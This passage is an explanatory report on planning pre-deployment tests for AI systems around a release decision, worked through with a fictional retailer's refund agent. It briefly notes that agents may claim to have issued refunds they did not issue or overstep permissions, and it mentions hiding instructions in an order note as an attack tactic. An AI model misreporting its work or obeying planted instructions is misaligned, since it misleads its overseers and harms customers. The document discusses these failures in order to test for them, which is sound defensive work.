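# Planning Pre-Deployment Tests of AI Systems Around the Release Decision

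## What a release decision needs to know

The release decision is the choice, made before an AI system goes into use, to release it, release it with restrictions, delay it, or withhold it. Restrictions can limit who may use the system, what it may do without a person's approval, or how much money it can move. A delay leaves the decision open while engineers fix something or testers gather more evidence, whereas withholding the system settles the decision, at least for that version. Pre-deployment testing provides evidence for the decision before customers or the public depend on the system.

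A fictional online retailer wants an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text) to handle 100,000 refund requests a month. The agent would read customers' messages, look up orders and pay refunds of up to $200. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, lists several familiar ways such systems can fail. A customer-service chatbot might make up a refund policy, while a more autonomous system might process the wrong refund, claim to have done something it has not done, or overstep its permissions.

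### Who decides, and what a mistake costs

The developer, the company that trains the model or builds the product, usually decides first whether to release it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes how to make this decision for the most advanced models on the European market. It is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one, and determines whether they are acceptable by criteria set out and justified in its own safety framework. If the risks are not acceptable, it adds protections and starts the assessment again. It must complete the full process at least once before placing the model on the market.

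Regulators mostly influence this decision without making it. Developers who sign the European Commission's code commit to deciding for themselves whether to proceed with development, sale or use. They then report what they did to the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI.

An organisation that deploys someone else's product must make its own release decision, and it may lack the information to make it well. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly licensed an AI platform under terms forbidding any "test or review" of it. The clause was removed only in last-minute negotiations. US federal agencies are in a stronger position because the White House budget office requires them to test high-impact systems in realistic conditions before deployment. However, this requirement is executive guidance, which a later administration can rescind. Ho and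 colleagues write that even sophisticated buyers often lack answers to basic questions, such as whether a system works as intended, for whom and at what cost.

The retailer is the deploying organisation. A developer has already decided to release the model that the refund agent uses, but the retailer still has to decide whether to deploy the agent.

A release decision can go wrong in two ways. A false pass is a test result that clears an unacceptable system. For every 1% of requests that the refund agent wrongly pays, the retailer makes 1,000 bad payments a month, worth $200,000 if they all reach the cap. Wrongful refusals lose the retailer less money but more goodwill. A false alarm is a test result that fails an acceptable system. False alarms are easy to overlook because nobody complains about a system that was never released, but the retailer keeps paying staff to answer messages the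 agent could have answered, customers wait longer, and engineers spend weeks repairing something that worked.

The relative harm of a false alarm and a false pass differs between systems and depends on which of the four options is chosen. If the retailer releases the agent with a cap of $50 instead of $200, the largest possible loss on a single payment falls by three quarters, so the retailer can accept weaker evidence. A developer whose model might help someone build a chemical weapon has no similarly easy way to limit the harm, and may reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid one false pass.

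### What the measurement is for, and what it measures

Suppose testers send the refund agent 200 trial requests and it pays the correct amount, or correctly refuses, in 188 of them. The retailer can't decide what to do from this 94% success rate alone. Whether 94% is good enough depends on what the 12 failures were, how closely the trial requests resembled real ones, and what the retailer would have done had the figure been 90% or 98%.

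In a test plan, a team writes down which tests it will run, on what, when, and what each result would lead to. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how evaluators should report their work, also asks them to name the concrete decisions that their results inform and the outcomes that would trigger a given action, such as shipping, redesign or closer monitoring.

Not every test has to be able to stop a release. *From More to Better* (2026), on experiments and evaluation in digital products, gives the example of a test that exposes a coding agent's weakness at one kind of debugging. The developers can use the result to fix the weakness, but whether it should delay the launch depends on how often users encounter it and how much damage it does. Other tests work as vetoes, in which a rare but damaging failure is enough to block a launch even if average quality has improved. Adding tests without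 giving each one a role makes the whole set harder to interpret.

The plan also has to specify what is being tested. The model is the trained network. The system is the model together with its tools, instructions, safeguards, users and operators. A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm, such as a filter, a permission limit or human approval. In the retailer's case, the model is a language model that many other companies may also use. The system includes the connection to the order database, the payment tool, the written refund policy, the $200 limit, the staff who take over difficult cases and the customers.

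Test results for a model do not automatically carry over to a product built on it. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, argue from their experience at Microsoft that a product may inherit a model's risk without inheriting the safety conclusion drawn about the model. The product can be safer or riskier than the model alone. If the payment tool rejects any refund above $200, a model that asks for $2,000 causes no loss. But a model with an excellent record can still pay the wrong person if the lookup tool returns another customer's order, and no test of the model alone would reveal that. The paper is a position paper with twelve illustrative products, not a study of incidents, so it does not measure how often this happens, though the mechanism is clear. Even under the European code, whose safety chapter applies to models and not to systems, developers are expected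 to consider the software into which others will foreseeably build the model.

Before choosing tests, planners also need to distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. A single verified transcript of the refund agent paying out on a stranger's order proves that it can, but not how often it would do so across 100,000 ordinary requests. A tendency is a rate, which has to be measured over a defined population of requests. Palia and colleagues warn in particular against estimating this rate from tests designed to find failures. Such tests show that a failure is possible, but their failure rate depends on how the testers searched.

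Whether a single verified failure or a failure rate matters more depends on the decision. If a model gives usable help with a chemical weapon, one verified instance may justify restricting access, and a precise failure rate adds little. A retailer whose refund agent occasionally overpays by three dollars needs to know little besides how often it does so.

### Three questions, in order

A release decision about a system meant to be useful requires answers to three questions. Their order is fixed because if the answer to one is "no", the later ones are usually not worth paying to answer.

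**Does the system work at all?** The first tests check whether the system can do its task under deliberately easy conditions. For the refund agent, that means a clearly written message, a valid order number, a database that responds, and a case that the refund policy plainly covers. If the agent fails here, the retailer can stop before paying for more realistic tests. Testing basic function first also guards against a misleading result in later fraud tests, which an agent that refuses every refund would pass despite being useless.

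**Does the whole system work reliably in use?** System-level reliability is how often the whole system behaves acceptably in real use. Suppose an agent handles all twenty tidy requests in a test correctly. Real customers leave out the order number, ask about two parcels in one message, or describe a problem the policy doesn't cover, and the database sometimes times out. The same agent may guess when an order number is missing, which the first test couldn't reveal because none of its requests lacked one.

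A test may also measure the wrong thing. Palia and colleagues point out that an agent may say it issued a refund when no money moved, and that an automated judge may reward a completed refund without checking whether the customer controlled the account or whether the policy allowed the payment. Evaluators testing reliability therefore have to check the ledger and the policy as well as the conversation. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, describes field testing as one way to get closer to actual use. Evaluators watch real users work with the system under regular conditions and record what they do, including any ways they find to bypass the system.

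**Does the system hold when someone tries to defeat it?** In this report, a countermeasure is a deliberate step by an adversary to defeat the system or its safeguards, though some security writers use the word for the defence. Suppose the refund agent has passed a good reliability test and handles 99% of ordinary requests acceptably. A fraudster then tries fifty wordings, finds one that reliably persuades the agent that a delivered parcel never arrived, and posts it on a forum. The next month, the agent receives hundreds of copies. The 99% estimate was sound for the customers the testers had in mind, but it doesn't predict how the agent will handle these requests.

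Red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and ways to misuse a system, addresses this question. Attackers adapt, so, as Palia and colleagues note, no finite set of attacks can cover all the plausible ones, a limit that field testing does not share. The result is evidence about the testers' search, so the retailer can learn that a given team failed to defraud its agent in a week, but not that nobody will succeed.

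People outside AI have confused these questions at much greater expense, as in the US missile defence programme. Gronlund, Wright and Young (2001) found in *An Assessment of the Intercept Test Program* that the programme's interceptors had hit mock warheads, but not under realistic conditions or against realistic decoys.

When the ability is dangerous, a "no" to the first question is good news, provided testers have tried hard and well to draw the ability out. If they could not get useful weapons advice from a model, for example, that may settle that part of the decision. If they could, the same questions apply to the safeguards: whether the filter catches such requests at all, whether it does so reliably across the ways people actually phrase them, and whether it still works against someone trying to get past it.

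### Why a benchmark score rarely settles it

The most widely available evidence about any AI model is its benchmark scores. A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers run so that people can compare models. Suppose the vendor of the model inside the refund agent advertises 85% on a public customer-service benchmark. That score isn't tied to the retailer's intended use, because the benchmark's imaginary shop has its own refund policy, its own tools and probably no fraudsters. It also comes without a threshold, so the retailer can't tell whether 85% is enough. Finally, it isn't linked to an action, because nobody at the retailer has said what they would do differently if the score were 75%.

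For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners in the United States in September 2024 and found them comfortable using benchmarks to compare models. In product and policy work, however, the practitioners often found benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions, and some built internal tests. A low score could stop a deployment, but a high score was not enough to secure one. The sample is small and the models are long out of date, but their complaint was that benchmark tasks differ from the eventual use, and a more capable model does not remove that difference. The paper also cites a study of five AI tools in a US hospital, none of which performed as well as their accuracy on expert-labelled data had led people to expect.

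*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) puts the problem in mathematical form. Let *S* be the set of possible systems. A benchmark is a function *E* that assigns each system a piece of evidence, such as a score, and the deployment decision is a function *D* that assigns each system an action. The benchmark settles the decision only if any two systems with the same evidence call for the same action:

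*E*(*s*) = *E*(*s′*) implies *D*(*s*) = *D*(*s′*).

Suppose two refund agents both score 85%. The first agent's mistakes are all needless refusals, which staff can correct in a minute, while the second's are payments to strangers. The retailer might release the first but should withhold the second. Measuring the score more carefully would not reveal this difference, so the retailer also needs to measure what kinds of errors each agent makes.

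The gap between what a benchmark measures and what matters in deployment can be large. In artificial settings built to study it, prediction intervals contained the true value 94.98% of the time for the quantity the benchmark measured, but only 10.07% of the time for a deployment quantity it left out. The 10.07% figure is not an estimate for real products. Replays of two scientific datasets, Tox21 on chemical toxicity and JARVIS on materials, are more useful to a tester. The procedure tested there first certified the cases that existing evidence could settle, then acquired the missing measurement for others. It cut false decisions from 1.19% to 0.027% on Tox21 and from 20.3% to 0.128% on JARVIS. Neither dataset involves an AI agent with customers, so the size of the improvement may not carry over.

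Benchmarks are still useful early on, when the retailer is choosing among several models to build with and wants to drop the weakest. Singapore AISI treats them as this kind of starting point. It also notes that no universal standard exists for pass marks on whole systems, because they depend largely on where a system will be used and what its failures would do. The retailer therefore has to set its own pass marks.

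## Writing down the decision before choosing the tests

The retailer has to set its own pass marks, and it should do so before it sees any results. Once the agent has scored 94%, the team behind it and a manager who never liked the project can each easily argue for a pass mark that gives the result they want.

The retailer therefore names the decision first, then lists the claims that would justify each option. For each claim, it picks a measure and a threshold, which is the measured value at which the action changes. It chooses tests after that. Teams may be tempted to start with tests because ready-made ones are easy to find. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, report a practitioner's complaint that teams are overwhelmed by prefabricated metrics and never look closely at their own data.

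### From the decision to the tests

The plan opens with the decision, the person who makes it, the date and the options. For the refund agent, the entry might read: "On 15 March, the head of operations will release the agent in full, release it with human approval for every refund above $50, or hold it." Under full release, the agent pays refunds of up to $200 on its own. Holding the agent delays its release, and staff keep handling refunds in the meantime.

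Each part of that entry affects the testing. The date rules out a field trial that ends in April, unless the retailer moves the decision. The name identifies the person whose questions the testers have to answer. The options determine how finely the testers have to measure. If the only options were "release" and "hold", they would need to locate one boundary, and the $50 option adds another.

The next step is to write down the claims that would justify each option. Full release is justified if the agent handles ordinary requests correctly, rarely pays a refund it shouldn't, rarely refuses one it should pay, and is hard to trick. The $50 option allows for more wrong payments, but it also requires that the staff who approve larger refunds catch the wrong ones, a claim planners easily forget.

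Writing claims out separately exposes gaps between them. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) describe a model that accurately predicts how long employees stay in a job, and an employer who takes a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. The accurate forecast supports neither the judgement about diligence nor the rejection. Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to state the exact claim they rely on, the evidence for it, and what they will do if the evidence fails, such as narrowing the use, gathering more evidence or withdrawing the claim. They are writing about decisions that affect people's rights, but the retailer can make the same mistake. Evidence that the agent follows the refund policy doesn't establish that it rarely pays wrongly if the policy has a loophole or the lookup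 tool returns the wrong order.

Each claim then needs a measure. The retailer counts a refund as wrongly paid if money left the account and either the policy didn't allow the payment or the recipient wasn't entitled to it. It divides the number of wrongly paid refunds by the number of all requests, including the ones the agent refuses, because the monthly volume of 100,000 is a count of requests.

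The threshold depends on the loss the retailer can bear. One wrongly paid refund per 1,000 requests means 100 a month, which costs at most 100 × $200 = $20,000. If the head of operations will accept a monthly loss of up to $20,000, the threshold for full release is one per 1,000, whatever rate the agent turns out to achieve.

The same budget gives a different threshold for the $50 option. If each wrong refund costs at most $50 on average, the retailer can afford $20,000 ÷ $50 = 400 wrong refunds a month, or four per 1,000 requests. Refunds above $50 meet that condition only if staff stop enough of the wrong ones. For example, staff have to catch at least three in four wrong $200 refunds to keep their average cost to $50 or less. If staff approve everything the agent sends them, the restriction has no effect and the threshold falls back to one per 1,000.

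A measured rate also comes with uncertainty, so the plan has to specify how sure the retailer must be. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, write the rule as follows, where *D* is a decision, *E* is the available evidence and *τ*(*D*) is the confidence that the decision requires:

Take action *D* if and only if Conf(*D* | *E*) > *τ*(*D*).

The organisation has to set the required confidence in advance, and it rises with the stakes and with the imbalance between the two possible errors. If the evidence falls short, the organisation can gather more, defer the decision or add controls. Srivastava and Sah compare two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced the model through a randomised rollout and logged every case in which a clinician overrode it. The other has only the accuracy figure, so it can't defend the same decision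 as confidently. Srivastava and Sah offer no new method for calculating confidence and leave the organisation to choose among existing ones, so their formula is mainly useful for making the organisation set its requirement before testing. For the retailer, the required confidence determines the sample size.

Srivastava and Sah also treat whether a system may operate and whether it deserves continued funding as separate questions. The refund agent likewise needs one threshold for wrong payments and another for needless refusals.

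Choosing the tests is now fairly mechanical. To estimate the rate of wrong payments, testers send realistic requests and check the payment ledger. To learn whether staff catch bad refunds, they plant some in the approval queue and count how many staff approve. The vendor's customer-service benchmark isn't relevant to any of the retailer's claims, so the plan omits it.

Nobody can foresee every failure, so criteria written in advance will miss some. The retailer can revise them as it learns, provided it records each change and makes it before the results it would affect come in. Starting tests early also helps. El Filali and Bedar call waiting until a system is "ready" one of the most common failures in evaluation, because small early tests let a team shape its success criteria during development instead of fitting them to a finished product. Their paper draws on industry practice and doesn't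 measure how common this failure is.

### The Integrated Decision Support Key

The US Department of Defense formally requires this kind of backward planning. Each weapons programme must include an Integrated Decision Support Key in its master plan for testing. The key is a table that links each decision in the programme to the test data it needs. Under the department's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), it lists the measures and criteria that a system must meet before the programme moves to its next decision, and the live tests and simulations that will supply the data.

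The programme manager builds the key by asking what the team already knows about the system, what it still needs to know, and by when, according to DAU's *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)*, a guide from the department's acquisition university. A similar key for the retailer might begin like this:

| Decision and date | Claim | Measure and threshold | Data needed | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
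| Full release, 15 March | The agent rarely pays wrongly | At most 1 wrongly paid refund per 1,000 requests | Realistic requests, checked against the ledger | 1 March |
| Approval above $50, 15 March | Staff catch wrong refunds | At least 3 in 4 caught | Wrong refunds planted in the approval queue | 1 March |

The key covers what each decision needs, and the decision table below sets out what happens when a result comes in.

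Several rules help enforce the key. A programme has to submit its final plan at least 30 days before the decision it informs, unless the parties agree on another schedule. Operational testing, which checks the system in realistic conditions, can't begin until the responsible official has approved the plan and its projected funding. Planners have to judge how much data they can reuse from earlier tests and how much independent testing they still need, considering, for example, how closely the earlier test environment resembled real operations. Contracts must give testers access to the supplier's test plans and data and, for AI components, to documentation of the training data. The contract that the law school nearly signed, which would have given up its right to test, would not have met this requirement.

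Test plans must also state entrance and exit criteria for each phase. Entrance criteria are the conditions for starting a phase, such as a stable version of the software and working logs. Exit criteria are the results a phase must produce before the next one begins. Defence programmes hold a readiness review between developmental testing, which gives engineers feedback on the design, and operational testing. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), reviewers look at the results so far, the remaining technical risks and the entrance criteria in the plan. For an AI system, testers should also expect to be asked whether the system behaved unexpectedly, in what conditions, and whether operators can spot and stop such behaviour.

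The guidebook warns that systems built on machine learning often behave well on average but very badly on particular inputs, and that small changes in input can produce sharply different outputs. Testers therefore usually have to measure average and worst-case performance separately, possibly with different methods. An exit criterion based on an average can't show that a system's worst case is acceptable, so the refund agent needs a rate for ordinary requests and a separate result for attacks.

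This guidance is current but probably won't be for long. In July 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* page still listed the 2024 manual and a companion manual on AI-enabled systems, with no changes to either. In June 2026, DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* listed no newer edition of the AI guidebook. But a November 2025 memorandum from the Secretary ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. The operational test office (DOT&E) has since promised in its *2025 Annual Report* to "reexamine and overhaul" its policy, guidance and manuals, so defence contractors should check for new versions. For other readers, the guidebook is also limited because it leaves a fuller treatment of generative AI, which the refund agent uses, to a later edition.

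### Results that inform, trigger review or block

Once the retailer has its measures, it has to decide how much power each one has over the release. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, describe a working set of rules for this. Their software, in use at an Italian consulting firm, checks systems that answer questions from a company's own documents. Each metric gets one of three modes:

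- **Observe:** a failure appears in the report but never affects the decision.
- **Review:** a failure sends the case to a person.
- **Block:** a failure stops the release.

Any failure on a short list of critical failures, including leaked personal data, blocks the release regardless of the mode chosen for the metric, so a configuration mistake can't switch off the most important checks.

For the refund agent, average reply length belongs in observe mode. Needless refusals belong in review mode, because a manager may reasonably accept a few more of them in exchange for fewer wrong payments. Wrong payments should block the release, but the retailer can't copy the AGO rule exactly. In AGO, a single blocked case blocks the whole test run, which suits failures that must never happen, such as showing a customer someone else's order. The retailer has already accepted one wrong payment per 1,000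 requests, so a single one in a test of several thousand requests shouldn't stop the release. The retailer should instead base the block on the rate of wrong payments.

AGO has four possible outcomes: promote, manual review, block and "not evaluable". The last exists because missing evidence never counts as a pass. If the language model that grades the answers returns a garbled score, AGO records an error and sends the case to a person. If the software recorded a zero instead, nobody could tell the garbled score from a very bad answer, and if it rounded the score into the valid range, it could record a pass without evidence.

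This rule matters because evidence rarely goes missing at random. Suppose the retailer runs 3,000 trial requests and loses the logs for 400 of them, and the agent made no wrong payments in the other 2,600. If the logs failed whenever the order database timed out, the missing 400 are the requests on which the agent was most likely to guess, so dropping them would make the agent look better than it is.

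A metric's mode should also depend on how well the metric works. Zeloni and colleagues tested how well two language models, used as graders, could detect answers that the source documents didn't support, with 1,200 public examples for each model. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the cheap grader, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 0.603, even though every score it returned was correctly formatted. GPT-4o scored 0.783 overall, but between 0.62 and 0.88 depending on the subject area. Both models are old and newer graders may do better, but the variation between subject areas is still a good reason to check a grader on the retailer's own cases. In AGO, metrics that depend on a grader normally start in review mode and can block only after the team has validated the grader against human labels.

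Good rules can reduce false passes but don't eliminate them. In simulations where a new version really was worse than the old one, AGO's stricter settings still promoted it 22.2% to 35.1% of the time, compared with 29.3% to 41.8% for a naive gate. A retailer that treated "promote" as proof of safety would therefore be wrong fairly often. Zeloni and colleagues intend the gate to escalate doubtful cases to people to decide.

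### How frontier developers write their thresholds

Companies that train the most capable models write similar rules for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels. A model reaches High capability if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

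Each level leads to an action. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that a High model needs safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one also needs them during development. An internal safety group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations. The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying it in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model called Astra. The wording follows the rule about missing evidence, since OpenAI treated being unable to rule out the capability as sufficient reason for an announcement.

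These levels are incomplete as a test plan. "Unprecedented new pathways to severe harm" describes an outcome, and testers still have to decide which measured result would indicate it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, criticizes the framework for including little about the evaluations themselves. The critique also points out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

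Anthropic has given itself more discretion. Its Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

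### Should written thresholds bind?

The main argument for binding commitments is that developers make them before they are under pressure to release. By the time a worrying result arrives, the developer has paid for the training run, customers are waiting, and a rival may be about to launch, so everyone involved has a reason to interpret the result generously. A commitment made before anyone knew which model would cross the threshold removes that option. It also gives outsiders something to check, whereas it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to use good judgement.

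Supporters of discretion reply that thresholds are guesses about models that don't exist yet. A badly placed threshold may stop a harmless model, or let a dangerous one through because the danger took a form nobody had written down. They also worry that a careful developer that pauses alone will lose the market to a careless one, and with it any influence over how the technology develops.

Much of the dispute is about what a rival's release changes. Suppose a competitor has already released a model that helps attackers break into computer networks. Withholding a second model with the same ability prevents little harm, because attackers can use the first. This is true only if the second model is no more capable, no cheaper and no easier to get than the first, and the developer has to establish that under the same pressure that made a binding commitment attractive. If every developer matches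 its rivals' weakest safeguards, safeguards across the industry will fall to the level of the least careful company's.

The case for a binding commitment therefore looks stronger when the harm is severe and hard to reverse. For example, a developer can't recall instructions for a weapon once someone has them. Even then, the commitment can allow exceptions if it specifies in advance what evidence would justify one, who judges that evidence, and when the company will publish its reasons. If a clause only permits adjustment, outsiders have nothing to check until it's too late.

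The retailer can allow more discretion because the head of operations can switch off the refund agent the same afternoon it starts losing money, which limits the loss. She can reasonably keep the power to override the decision table, as long as she writes down her reason before the release.

### Why the stages run in order

Testing basic function first, then reliability, then attacks saves money if testing stops at the first failure, and it also keeps the results valid. Reliability testing usually leads engineers to change the agent's instructions or tools, so an attack test run before those changes would cover an outdated version of the agent.

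The obvious objection to a strict order is that it finds adversarial problems last, when they take the most work to fix. Suppose the lookup tool accepts any email address a customer types without checking whose it is. Ordinary customers type their own, so the agent passes its reliability test. In the final week, an attack tester types a stranger's address and collects the stranger's refund. To fix this, the retailer makes customers log in first, which changes nearly every conversation, so it has to repeat much of the reliability test.

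Experience with weapons programmes suggests that the problem is real. The US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that many programmes still follow a slow, linear approach in which late tests reveal problems that nobody had planned for. It recommends involving testers from the start and testing in repeated cycles. The expected time to deliver a first capability averaged about 12 years across 79 major programmes in 2025, up from about 10 years across 82 programmes in 2019. These figures don't show how much of the delay comes from the order of testing. GAO puts much of the blame on unrealistic plans that testing merely exposes, and it didn't examine adversarial tests in particular. Still, the advice to look for expensive problems early also applies to the refund agent.

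A short attack test before reliability testing begins addresses most of the objection. Two people from the fraud team spend a day or two trying the tricks they already know, such as typing another customer's details, claiming that a manager has approved the refund, or hiding instructions in an order note. They are looking for flaws that would force a redesign.

Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that a round of reliability testing costs $40,000 and there is a 30% chance that the agent has a flaw whose repair would invalidate the results. If the early test finds half of such flaws, it has a 15% chance of saving $40,000, which is worth $6,000 on average. At a cost of $2,000, the early test is worth running. It might not be if repairs rarely required repeating the reliability testing.

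The early test can give a reason to block the release, but passing it isn't enough to approve the agent, because two people trying familiar tricks for a day cover few of the possible attacks and the agent will change before release. The full attack test stays at the end, on the version that customers will use.

### The refund agent's decision table

Before testing starts, the retailer writes a decision table that links each possible test result to an action. Here "wrong refunds" means wrongly paid refunds, measured over realistic requests.

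| Stage | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Basic function | Fewer than 48 of 50 simple requests handled correctly | Hold and repair |
| Basic function | At least 48 of 50 | Run the early attack test |
| Early attack test | A flaw that requires a redesign | Hold and redesign |
| Early attack test | No such flaw | Start reliability testing; claim no credit for security |
| Reliability | At most 1 wrong refund per 1,000 requests | Full release stays possible; start attack testing |
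| Reliability | More than 1 and at most 4 per 1,000, and staff catch at least 3 in 4 wrong refunds above $50 | Only approval above $50 stays possible; start attack testing |
| Reliability | Any higher rate, or more than 1 per 1,000 with staff catching fewer than 3 in 4 | Hold |
| Reliability | More than 2% of valid requests refused | Head of operations reviews before any release |
| Attack | No repeatable way to obtain a wrong refund within the agreed effort | Release in the form that the reliability result allows |
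| Attack | A repeatable method that works only above $50, and that staff catch | Release with approval above $50 |
| Attack | Any other repeatable method | Hold |
| Any stage | The agent reveals another customer's order, even once | Hold |
| Any stage | A required result is missing or invalid | Hold until testers supply it |

When two rows apply, or a result is too imprecise to place in a single row, the retailer takes the more cautious action. For example, if the test can't distinguish a rate of 0.8 wrong refunds per 1,000 from a rate of 1.5, the retailer can't choose full release based on that result.

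The attack rows are stricter than the reliability rows because requiring approval for refunds above $50 does much less against fraud than against honest mistakes. The agent makes honest mistakes at a fairly steady rate, so the requirement limits their damage. But a fraudster whose method works at any amount will ask for $49 hundreds of times. The requirement helps against fraud only if the method depends on a large refund, for example because it exploits a special rule for expensive items.

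The limits of one and four wrong refunds per 1,000 follow from the $20,000 budget, as does the requirement that staff catch three in four. The 48 out of 50 and the 2% are judgement calls, and the retailer should label them as such so that nobody later mistakes them for calculations. The head of operations then signs and dates the table before the first test. If she changes a number afterwards, the old version stays on file next to the new one, with her reason for the change.

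## Checking whether a test could change the decision

The decision table assigns an action to every test result, but some of the tests in it may not be worth running. If the head of operations would hold the refund agent whether it passed or failed a test, the retailer might as well skip that test. Before paying for a test, the retailer should estimate its value of information, which is how much better the decision is likely to be with the result than without it.

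### Calculating what a test is worth

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out the calculation for business decisions, such as whether to accept a shipment of parts that may contain defects. The decision maker lists the available actions and the possible states of the world, puts a value on each action in each state, and gives each state a probability. These starting probabilities are called the prior. Without a test, the best action is the one with the highest average value. The decision maker then goes through the possible test results one at a time, updates the probabilities for each, and finds the best action again. The value of information is the average gain:

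*V* = E[max over *a* of E(*u*(*a*, *θ*) | *z*)] − max over *a* of E(*u*(*a*, *θ*))

Here *a* is an action, *θ* is the true state, *u*(*a*, *θ*) is the value of the action in that state, and *z* is the test result. The outer average in the first term weights each possible result by its probability. A result that leaves the action unchanged adds no value, so a test has value only if at least one possible result would change the action.

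Before costs, *V* can't be negative, because the decision maker can always ignore the result. If a test is free and its result might change the decision, waiting for the result is strictly better than deciding now, according to a basic theorem in the lecture notes *Sequential Decisions*. Real tests cost money and take time, so Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract a test's cost from its value to get its net gain.

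Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 20% chance that the refund agent is unacceptable. Releasing an acceptable agent is worth 1, releasing an unacceptable one is worth −10, and holding is worth 0. Releasing without a test is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 on average, so the retailer holds. If *p* is the chance that the agent is unacceptable, releasing is better than holding only if (1 − *p*) − 10*p* is above zero, so *p* must be below 1/11, or about 9.1%.

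One available test passes 10% of bad agents (its false pass rate) and fails 10% of good ones (its false alarm rate). Out of 1,000 agents like this one, 800 would be good and 720 of those would pass, while 200 would be bad and 20 of those would pass. Only 20 of the 740 passing agents, or 2.7%, would be bad, so the retailer releases after a pass. The average value per agent tested is (720 × 1 − 20 × 10) ÷ 1,000 = 0.52. Without the test, the retailer would hold and get 0, so the test is worth 0.52.

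A cheaper test fails only 60% of bad agents and the same 10% of good ones. 720 good agents and 80 bad ones pass, so a pass lowers the chance that the agent is bad from 20% to 10%. That is still above the 9.1% threshold, so the retailer holds the release whether the agent passes or fails, and the test is worth 0.

If the retailer runs the weaker test twice and requires two passes, 648 good agents and 32 bad ones pass. The chance that a passing agent is bad falls to 4.7%, so the retailer releases the agent, and the plan is worth 0.33.

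| Plan | Chance that the agent passes | Chance that a passing agent is bad | Action after a pass | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger test | 74% | 2.7% | Release | 0.52 |
| Weaker test, once | 80% | 10% | Hold | 0 |
| Weaker test, twice | 68% | 4.7% | Release | 0.33 |

A manager who reviewed the tests one at a time would have cut the weaker test, because a single run of it can't change the decision. The test is useful only if it is run twice and the runs are independent. If the second run reuses the same cases and misses the same flaws, passing both runs is no stronger evidence than passing one.

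To compare these values with a budget, suppose one unit is $100,000. A good agent saves the retailer $100,000 in its first year. A bad agent that wrongly pays 1% of requests at the $200 cap would lose $1 million in five months, and the retailer might not notice sooner because customers rarely complain about refunds they weren't owed. The stronger test is worth $52,000, so it is a reasonable purchase at $40,000. A perfect test, which would fail every bad agent and pass every good one, would be worth 0.8 units, or $80,000. The retailer can therefore reject any test that costs more than that without working out how accurate it is.

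### Options, repairs and timing

The value of a test also depends on what the retailer could do with the result. Suppose it could also release the agent with human approval required above $50, which is worth 0.4 if the agent is good and −2 if it is bad. Without a test, the retailer still holds, because the restricted release is worth −0.08 on average. If the agent passes the weaker test once, the restricted release is worth 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.16. The agent passes 80% of the time, so the test is worth 0.8 × 0.16, or about 0.13 ($13,000). It was worth nothing when the only choices were full release and hold.

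The same reasoning applies to repairs. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove that a finding about a deployed agent has no value exactly when the best repair is the same under every finding. This happens when engineers have no time to repair anything, or when repairs cost nothing and engineers have time for all of them, because they would then fix everything. Between these extremes, a test helps engineers choose. If they can make only one of two candidate repairs before the release, the test is worth the difference in size between the two flaws, since it stops them from fixing the smaller one. Zhang and Esposito derive these results from a model rather than from data, but a planner can use them as a quick check. For example, a test has no value for a release if it finishes two days beforehand, when nobody could repair the agent and the head of operations has already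 decided to go ahead.

A test can also finish too early. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 scored recordings from March to August 2026. The agent's reliability changed even between its engineers' logged updates. After about five weeks, uncertainty about its current reliability had grown as large as the biggest change they saw across any update. The five-week figure is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden changes in one product. Still, the retailer's model vendor can change a model without changing its name, so a January test is weaker evidence for a decision on 15 March than one that finishes on 1 March.

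### How many trials a rare failure needs

So far we have taken each test's error rates as given. When the retailer measures wrong payments, it sets those rates by choosing how many trial requests to run and how many failures to accept.

The threshold for full release is one wrong refund per 1,000 requests. If the agent's true failure rate is *r*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *r*)^*n*. For 95% confidence, the retailer picks *n* so that an agent exactly at the threshold would have a clean run only 5% of the time:

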